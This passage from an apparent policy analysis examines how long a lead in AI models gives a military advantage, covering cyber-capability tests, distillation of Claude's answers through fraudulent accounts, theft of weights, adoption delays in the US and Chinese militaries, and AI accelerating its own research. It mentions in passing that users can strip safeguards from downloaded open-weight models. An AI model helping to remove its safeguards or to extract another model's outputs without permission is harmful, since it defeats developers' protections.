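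Followers' models are often cheaper, which can partly make up for lower quality. One full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one run with Anthropic's models. Repeated attempts help when failure is a matter of chance, but not when the model cannot do one of the steps at all.

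A lead in AI models can survive slow military adoption because the rival's army also needs time to adopt AI. If both armies need two years to put a new model to use and the rival gets its model four months later, the leader still has a four-month window. The lead disappears only if the rival's army adopts the model at least four months faster. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI, but this reasoning leaves out the rival's own delay.

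Unreleased models make the true gap uncertain in both directions. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out that China operates models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch notes that American companies also hold back some of their best models. It adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train with the public tests in mind. Both of Epoch's points suggest that its four-month figure is too low.

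### Published research and downloadable models

A follower can learn much from what the leader publishes. Researchers posted nearly 45,000 AI papers to open preprint servers in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021, according to a Modern War Institute article by Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute. Even a result without full instructions helps other laboratories, because they learn that the work is worth attempting. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team with only limited public information nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, several laboratories produced their own within months.

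A laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need about three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

Open weights remove even that delay, because the user receives a finished model. A country with no AI industry can download the files and run them on its own computers, where nobody else can monitor their use. AISI notes that the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies and that users can remove the safeguards. Since Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, a third country doesn't have to wait long after China catches up.

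### Distillation

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers so that it responds in the same way. This works even when the stronger model's weights are secret, because the follower needs only the answers, which the owner sells to any customer.

In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. Elbaum, who mentions only DeepSeek and Moonshot, says the allegation involves millions of queries from thousands of fraudulent accounts. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, called American companies' query services an "unprotected pipeline" for intellectual property. By June a bill on the subject was before Congress. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Even if they did collect Claude's answers,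 that would not show how much their models improved as a result.

Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from Claude. About four billion are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model, so MiniMax could have collected enough to improve its own models. The benefit also depends on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics test. A model trained on R1's output scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

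Elbaum considers it "highly likely" that distillation explains a significant part of China's progress. He argues largely by elimination, since Chinese laboratories have too little computing power to discover everything by trial and error. Epoch is more cautious, guessing that distillation lets a laboratory come close to the leaders with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. A distilled model may do well mainly on the kinds of question it trained on, and advanced reasoning usually requires a model to practise on problems itself.

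Kimi K3 may be an example of these limits. When AISI and CAISI tested it together in the summer of 2026, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason. Kimi K3 may have trailed because American companies restrict advanced cyber requests, and a student model cannot learn from answers its teacher refuses to give.

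### Stolen weights and independent discovery

Stealing a model's weights would be faster than distillation. The weights are computer files, so a thief with suitable hardware could run the leader's model with all its capabilities, without training anything. The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 showed how quickly outsiders can build on a finished model. The Pentagon runs some commercial models on classified networks with no connection to the internet. This protects those copies, but the developer still has its own and serves the public.

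A thief would get only one version of a model and would fall behind again unless it could improve that version or steal the next one. A government that stole a model would probably conceal the theft, so the lags that researchers calculate from public releases would not reflect it. The leader might then plan a campaign around a lead it had already lost.

Rivals may also make the same discovery independently. Nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, according to Dotterrer, so China doesn't need American-trained researchers to do advanced work. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to its *GLM-5.3* model page, both models use the same base, and every gain came from further training. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training, more than doubling GLM-5.2's results on tests of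 exploiting flaws. Z.ai's account doesn't rule out distillation, since further training can include another model's answers.

### Unequal computing power

Computing power is the main barrier to catching up. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Elbaum puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. Laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for training the models they release, so a laboratory with less computing power is limited to fewer experiments as well as smaller models.

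General progress in software explains only part of how quickly followers catch up. Dotterrer reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about three each year, or 1.9 over a seven-month lag. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 25 months to reach the leader's present level through software progress alone. The measured lags are much shorter, which suggests that followers also gain from copying and distillation, or are unusually efficient. Part of the explanation may be that laboratories differ less in the computing power behind individual models than in their budgets.

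Access to chips could change the balance, but that access is hard to predict. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters of AI chips relied mainly on that generation. By June 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but The Cipher Brief reported that Nvidia had delivered none because the Chinese government was steering companies towards domestic chips. Chinese laboratories can also rent computing power abroad or buy smuggled chips. Epoch thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said it may be widening.

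A lead in computing power still matters after a rival's models catch up in quality. If two countries have equally good models that need the same hardware, the one with five times the capacity can run about five times as many copies, so it could search more software for flaws or analyse more drone video. The contest of quantity predicted in the attrition essay would then be between data centres as well as weapons factories. On present figures, the United States would start well ahead.

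### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one of the two models behind the jump of April 2026. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 7 April it gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they could repair important software before others had similar tools.

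Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of cyber tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws.

It's less clear how far ahead Mythos was at finding flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as Mythos discoveries. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

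| Event in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, 16 June | 70 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, 14 August | 129 |
| Z.ai's planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, late August | About 143 |

GPT-5.5 soon closed part of the gap. It became the second model to complete one of AISI's full simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Claims that it equaled Mythos Preview often relied on results from an early version of that model, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

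In June, security researchers said GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. This is weak evidence about the lead, because Mythos's advantage was least clear in bug-finding. The full CAISI assessment found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

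GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai considered it so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic later tested it on ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference could easily be chance. Anthropic published the result as a warning about open-weight models, so it had a reason to emphasise GLM-5.3's capability.

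By that test, the lead over Chinese models lasted about four months, or nearly five if counted until anyone could download the rival model. Epoch's October estimate that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months may imply a longer lead. That lag goes back to January or February, before Mythos Preview, if counted from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, but only to about the time Mythos appeared if counted from October. Four months is therefore a reasonable minimum, and the lead may have lasted longer across cyber work as a whole.

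Even so, Z.ai caught up on this one test much faster than the 11 months in the earlier example, which assumed that the follower keeps its old pace. Followers may speed up once they know that a leap is possible.

Defenders achieved a lot in those months. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos and other leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Part of the increase in flaws found probably came from the extra money that Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme put into searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

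Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the repair, and a published repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit some flaws in Firefox after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A state that used a cyber lead to strengthen its own networks would therefore need time to distribute repairs as well as to find flaws.

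### Would withholding a model lengthen the window?

Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, proposed in June 2026 giving the US military the most capable models before anyone else. Pentagon staff would work inside AI companies and watch for major advances months before release. When they found one, the National Security Council could designate the model as important for "strategic overmatch", which would give the company legal protection for delaying its release. The government would pay the company for lost sales, and the military would use the delay to adapt the model to its own data and systems.

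A recent executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The framework is meant for security, but Elbaum proposes extending the period so that the military can gain an advantage.

If rivals can start copying a model only after its release, and both armies are equally quick to put it to use, the leader's window is the military's head start plus the time rivals need to copy the model. If copying takes four months, a 30-day head start lengthens the window from four months to five, and a four-month head start doubles it to eight.

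Elbaum considers the objection that a head start has limited value because an adversary can send a model hundreds of thousands of queries within days of its release. Such copying makes D short but does not eliminate H. He replies that companies release new models every four to six months, so the United States will be launching the next model by the time a rival has copied the last. This would keep the United States a generation ahead in models, but the military would have to adapt each one before the next arrived. Each generation would still have to produce a military result within its own window.

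A more serious problem for the proposal is that a rival can also catch up without distillation. A rival that could reach the same level by itself in seven months will do so however long the leader withholds its model. If copying the model takes four months once it is released, withholding it for more than three months does not extend the lead.

A competitor's release can end the benefit even sooner. GPT-5.5 went on sale 16 days after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. If a Chinese laboratory needed four months to learn what it could from GPT-5.5, it would get close to Mythos about four and a half months after the preview, even if Anthropic never released Mythos. GLM-5.3 appeared at about that time, though there is no public evidence that Z.ai learned from GPT-5.5.

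Withholding a model from public release has not clearly delayed rivals so far, although Epoch expects it to make distillation harder. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks 131 days after Anthropic put that model on public sale, and GLM-5.3 matched the restricted Mythos Preview on ExploitBench after 129 days. The tests differ, and Mythos was a bigger jump, so Z.ai might have caught up sooner with unrestricted access to Mythos.

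A government could reliably lengthen the window only if every company with a comparable model waited. Elbaum recognises that fierce competitors will be reluctant to wait and hopes payments will persuade them. Even then, the delay would cover only companies willing to cooperate with Washington. The White House framework reportedly does not include open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, and Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have no end date for their limits on who can use their most capable cyber models.

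There is also no agreed target for how long the lead should be. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Under the window test, the lead in a particular war has to last longer than the campaign if the two armies adopt models equally quickly.

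## How long armed forces take to put AI into use

Most public evidence on delays in military adoption of AI comes from the United States, which has the leading models and is unusually open about its failures.

### Eight bottlenecks in the US military

Steckler examined these delays in an August 2026 study published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. He drew on his past service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He chose autonomous drones as his case because they are among the hardest AI systems to adopt. They need factories, onboard computers and trained crews as well as software.

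The study explains why adoption is slow, but it doesn't measure how many months each bottleneck adds. Several of its examples involve older equipment with little or no AI. This table summarises how Steckler expects each bottleneck to change.

| Bottleneck | Outlook in peacetime | Outlook in an all-out war with a major power |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Nearly solved for large aircraft, but small drones need breakthroughs | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain |
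| Military culture | Could take years to change | Resists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucracy | Reforms under way, with uncertain results | Eases quickly |
| Politics | Broad support for faster buying, but unreliable budgets | Among the first to ease |
| Industry | More money, but weak manufacturing | Higher output, but some parts stay scarce |
| Testing | Slow and expensive | Faster, with a minimum standard of safety |
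| Integration into units | Months or years, even for proven equipment | Still very complex |
| Human oversight | Limits speed for now | Some steps speed up, but people still approve attacks |

The first technical problem is recognising what is on the ground. The best object-detection models that run on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Better training data would help, but the military has little that it can use. The robotaxi company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, but nobody has similar data for a future battlefield.

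Adoption-capacity theory predicts cultural resistance, and Steckler's main example of it comes from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the aircraft worked alone. The Army later paired the Apache with an ageing drone called the Shadow, mainly to help the helicopter's crew see more. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left it behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025.

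Bureaucracy hindered Replicator, a programme the Biden administration launched in 2023 to deliver several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that it had to use the armed services' existing contracts, and that one office managed the Switchblade aircraft while another managed its warhead. The Pentagon has since merged such offices and abolished its slow process for setting requirements. Steckler supports faster buying but warns that companies may no longer know what to build.

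Congress also causes delays. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on something better suited to jamming, but lawmakers have repeatedly stopped it. Industry is a harder problem because the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons.

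Armed forces can still put simple hardware into use quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to build LUCAS, an attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. It is unclear how many the company can make.

Testing can take much longer than building. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012, and it flew a year later, but the Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine used to take between one and two years to approve uncrewed systems and now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something fails, his side stops using it. This approach works for cheap drones with human pilots, but a faulty autonomous weapon might attack friendly troops. Steckler therefore opposes the Pentagon's decision in 2025 to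 cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%.

Once a weapon works, units still have to learn to use it. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. Human approval adds delay during operations. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Commanders can shorten those waits by changing the rules, but someone still has to decide whether to fire.

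Steckler expects war to remove much of the political and bureaucratic delay. This only partly helps the breakthrough argument, because a leading country that plans to win with a surprise attack has to equip its forces in peacetime, when most of these delays would still apply in full. Even a war may not be urgent enough to end them. In Iraq, American troops waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and hundreds died in the meantime.

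### The 30-day directive

The Pentagon has tried to speed up adoption through an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out in a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He told the department's AI office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department was to treat suppliers' ability to meet that schedule as a main criterion when buying models. Hegseth also created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

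The order requires a schedule that makes deployment possible within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for training units or changing how they fight.

The best public evidence on compliance comes from GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 9 February the Pentagon announced plans to add ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By June the launch was expected in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel's (2026) *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. ChatGPT went live on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. That was 203 days after the announcement.

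Grok may have taken even longer. Hegseth promised it in January, and although MeriTalk's February article described it as already on the platform, BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* found no confirmation that it had arrived.

These delays include the work of connecting new suppliers, so they don't prove that the Pentagon missed its 30-day target. A supplier already on the portal may be able to install its next model much faster. A proper check would compare the release date of each model version with the date military users received it. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on deployment speed, but they go to the deputy secretary rather than the public.

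The Pentagon's inspector general has not announced an audit of the 30-day target either. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (June 2026) opened a review of unfinished recommendations from five earlier evaluations. One of these concerned Maven, the American targeting system, but the notice does not mention the 30-day target.

GenAI.mil has spread quickly. By July it had 1.7 million users, out of about three million military and civilian staff, and more than 100,000 custom AI agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). But BGR reports that users praised it mainly for writing memos, slides and award recommendations, and that some doubted it would do much more. Even if the Pentagon always met its deadline, giving these users a better chatbot would not make the force better armed.

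The Pentagon is also testing AI agents that fill in the paperwork for security approval. If they work, they could remove some of the delay before new software reaches a military network. They would do little to speed up manufacturing and testing drones or training their crews.

### China as a faster adopter

Shannon Vaughn argues in *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, January 2026) that China's military AI effort is better understood as a contest of adoption than of technology. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to remove the barriers between civilian inventors and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The state directs universities and laboratories towards military needs and opens defence contracts to ordinary companies. The PLA can then buy a military version of a commercial technique and expand its use through further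 contracts and experiments with doctrine.

Vaughn's main evidence is a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of 2,857 AI-related PLA contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence research institutes were at the centre of this market, but many less traditional suppliers also won contracts.

Contract notices show that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of suppliers, but not how long it took to put the products to use or whether soldiers found them useful. Judged by contracts alone, Replicator might have looked like a success as soon as the Pentagon signed them. The Modern War Institute also describes China's effort as an adoption contest, but it cites Vaughn for this, so it isn't independent support.

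China has other advantages that should help it field new systems. Steckler reports that Chinese companies supply more than 80% of the world's commercial drones, and that the PLA is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. That training could help China catch up sooner without copying anything. China also produces nearly twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States, and its share of top AI researchers rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%.

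China's clearest constraint is a shortage of chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. In the same comments, which leaked in July 2026, he said he expected the shortage to last at least three years. The shortage would slow the development of Chinese models more than their military use, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the government could give the PLA priority.

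Evidence about delays inside the PLA is much harder to find. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have had little chance to learn in combat which new systems fail. Their testing and training may be as slow as the Americans', but a Chinese officer could hardly publish a study like Steckler's. Comparing China's plans with the failures Americans have published therefore makes China look faster than the evidence supports. Vaughn's argument is plausible, but it provides no basis for estimating how long the PLA takes to put AI into use.

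### From the data centre to the drone

The most capable AI models run in data centres, and a drone can use one only while it has a connection. The enemy will try to jam that connection. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will have poor communications or none. A drone needs to carry its own model to work in those conditions.

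Large AI models are hard to run on small drones. According to CSET, chips designed for use on board a device do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than those in data centres, and many devices lack the memory for a large model. A more powerful chip needs a bigger battery, and the extra weight can make a small drone impractical.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from GovAI, the research organisation where Steckler also works, describes the resulting trade-off. Small, specialised models react quickly but cannot handle many of the decisions a human pilot makes. Large general-purpose models can interpret a complicated scene but are too slow for many drone tasks, and their developers have not shown that they work reliably in changing conditions. GovAI therefore expects advanced autonomy to appear first on small numbers of large, expensive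 aircraft and on drones that use remote computers.

GovAI forecasts that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's leading ones can fit on most drones. The forecast assumes that drone hardware limits stay about the same and that AI models keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate. Slower efficiency gains would lengthen the wait, while better chips or batteries could shorten it. The Modern War Institute says that leading capabilities reach consumer computers within 12 months. This is consistent with the low end of GovAI's range, since a desktop computer has far more power available than a small drone.

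The forecast covers only whether a model will fit on a drone. A drone carrying a 2026-level model in 2028 could still react too slowly to hit a moving truck. Even the low end of the range is three times as long as the four-month gap between the best open and closed models.

A rival faces the same physical limits, so a long wait does not by itself erase the leader's advantage. But the United States could lose that advantage because its best models are hard to adapt for drones. American companies keep their models' weights secret and put little effort into making the models small enough to run outside data centres. The companies may also refuse to send the models into combat zones, where an enemy could steal the weights from a crashed drone. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows only cloud use, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

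Engineers can train an open-weight model on military data and shrink it without anyone's permission. GovAI warns that Chinese open-weight models may become better than any American model that the US military can put on a drone. In that case, a country whose data-centre models are four months ahead could still have worse models on its drones.

China also has a weakness in chips for onboard AI. The most widely used are Nvidia's Jetsons, which both Chinese and Russian users buy. Russia obtains them through unofficial channels, so the United States cannot easily cut off the supply. Other manufacturers claim to offer cheaper or more efficient chips.

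### How a four-month lead disappears

Suppose two countries want to put a new model on their attack drones, and the leader has it four months before the rival. The leader needs one month to approve the model for military networks, six to make it fit the drone, five to test it and six to train units. Its fielding time is therefore 18 months. The rival does the same work in 12 months, because it tests less and its engineers already know how to shrink the model. Then

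F = 1 + 6 + 5 + 6 = 18 months

C = 4 + 12 = 16 months

window = 16 − 18 = −2 months.

The rival's drones are ready two months before the leader's, so the leader has no window. It meets the 30-day target in this example, but the target affects only the first of the leader's 18 months. If approval took seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the leader would be eight months behind.

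To recover its four-month window, the leader would have to cut six months from steps such as testing and training, and accept more failures in battle. A countermeasure such as decoys or nets could still end its advantage sooner.

### Updates to equipment already in service

The leader can avoid most of this delay if its forces already have the equipment and need only new software. Suppose it can test an update and send it to its drones within one month, while a rival takes four months to get an equally good model. Even if the rival's army adopts that model the day it gets it, the leader will have had an advantage for at least three months, unless the rival finds a countermeasure sooner.

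The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, so by the time Claude was available, analysts already had the maps, data links and training to use it. Adding Claude changed how quickly they could work without requiring a new aircraft or missile.

An update can also give a drone some of the ability of a model too large for it to carry. Engineers can use the model in a data centre to write better navigation or tracking software, then install only the finished program on the drone. Anthropic reports on Drone-Bench, a test in which the AI testing firm Andon gave five drone-software tasks to 15 models from three companies. Newer models did steadily better, and by mid-2026 the leading results were close to the test's baseline on four of the tasks, but only about 47% of the baseline on the fifth, reconstruction.

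This route has limits. GovAI notes that the safeguards on American models can stop drone developers from using them to write software for military autonomy. New code can't add a missing sensor or more memory, and fitting it to Ukraine's mix of handmade and factory-built drones takes hours of engineering work. To reduce such problems, Hegseth told programme managers in his memo to buy systems that outside companies can modify without the original contractor's help.

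Updates need testing too, because a fault could reach every machine at once. THAAD, an American missile defence system, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020, 12 years after it first entered service.

Commanders can also delay an update. A defence official told Steckler that a warship's captain postponed installing AI-based software during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024 because of doubts about relying on it in combat.

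## Whether far more capable AI would be an exception

Slow adoption can erase a four-month lead if the lead doesn't grow while the leader's forces prepare to use it. But the lead might grow if AI took over most AI research. Each model would help build a better one, so the leader could pull further ahead every month and use its models to invent many new weapons, countermeasures and manufacturing methods at once. Some writers expect that the first state to reach this stage will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning dominance over all other states, including nuclear powers.

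### The case for a lead of months

*The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) is the best-known version of this argument. It is part of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He invests in AI and so has a financial interest in the subject, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted.

His argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. A state that had it could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, and might develop a century's worth of military technology in under ten years. Once AI could also control robots, automated factories might raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. The leading state would then have more drones as well as better ones, so it would also win a war of attrition.

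Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. If AI improved itself fast enough, he writes, a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because in that time a country could go from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. The leading country might not need to equip its forces widely, because its AI could shut down the enemy's military by hacking or use a limited number of drones to threaten every enemy leader.

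Aschenbrenner's examples from past wars are weak support. He attributes the victory over Iraq to a technical lead of 20 to 30 years, but Biddle's simulations suggest that the same equipment would have done far worse against a well-prepared defender. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. His other example is an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, but Iranian attacks did much more damage in the 2026 war.

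A numerical example shows how a lead could grow. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, four months later. At month 0, the leader's models begin to speed up its research, and the pace then doubles every two months. This table measures progress by how long the research would have taken at the old pace.

| Month | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 months | 4 months |
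| 4 | 8.7 months | 0 | 8.7 months |
| 8 | 43 months | 8.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 12 | 182 months | 43 months | 11.5 years |

The rival still gets each model four months after the leader, but by month 12 those four months equal 11.5 years of research at the old pace. A gap that large could shorten the exploitation time, E. A rival that found a counter to one new weapon would also face several newer ones. But the leader would still need time to build and distribute hardware, so it would benefit first from advances it could use as software.

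### Two conditions for dominance

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They grant this advantage only for the sake of argument, to criticise the case for racing to build superintelligence.

One condition is that military capability must leap extremely rapidly or discontinuously. If it rose gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger early enough to interfere. The other is that superintelligence must undermine the rival's deterrents, especially its ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Even a state that could win every battle would have to hold back if its rival could still destroy its cities.

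*Against racing to AGI* describes AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, no single step brings dominance. AI that accelerated its own development could still open a large enough gap, because the leader would climb many levels in the months it took the rival to reach the leader's current level.

### How close AI is to accelerating itself

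Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps researchers find better algorithms. This feedback can still fade, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates by itself only if

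r × h × m > 1.

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, h is how much a one-point gain in AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort, and m is how strongly capability rises with efficiency. The authors estimate r at about 1 and m at about 6.5, so h must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also tripled. Each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, those seven points must raise research effort about threefold, or roughly 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised research effort by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so seven points would not quite double it.

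By this estimate, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but the result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The calculation uses an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. The paper also cites an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, a level AI has already passed. But research effort may be growing faster than the authors assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The authors call their calibration very rough and think the return per point has been rising.

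More direct evidence is also mixed. Technical workers told METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four times. Both estimates rely on people's judgements of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write whole files. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced. The spending data show how much researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

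The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has also tested AI on a real research task, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In the contest, 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy gains, but AI would face the same difficulty in improving itself.

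### Growth spurts and narrow gains

Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of its own development until another part slows progress. If software already runs at 50% of a chip's possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed on that chip. Research might also run short of data, computing power for experiments, or human judgement about which ideas to pursue.

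A temporary spurt would give the leader a much smaller opportunity. Suppose that in the earlier example the leader's research returns to its old pace at month 8, when it is 2.9 years ahead. The rival goes through the same spurt four months later, so by month 12 the gap is back to four months. The leader would be more than two years ahead for only about three months. To win a war with that lead, it would have to invent something, equip its forces and reach its objective before the rival caught up.

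The acceleration could also be narrow. AI tends to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Progress on those tasks would help with hacking and with the software in existing weapons, but much less with a submarine sensor that engineers have to test at sea. A country could therefore have extraordinary AI researchers and still develop physical weapons at close to the usual speed.

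None of this rules out a long acceleration. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) is a short commentary by two of the paper's authors, who work at METR. It found the evidence for each possible bottleneck less than overwhelming and could not exclude an "extended and rapid acceleration". A leap of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe is therefore possible, but present evidence doesn't show that one has begun.

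### The limits of a superior intelligence

If one country developed much more capable AI, its opponent would still respond. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this response would limit the advantage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Weisiger leaves open when AGI might arrive and considers what it could do in war.

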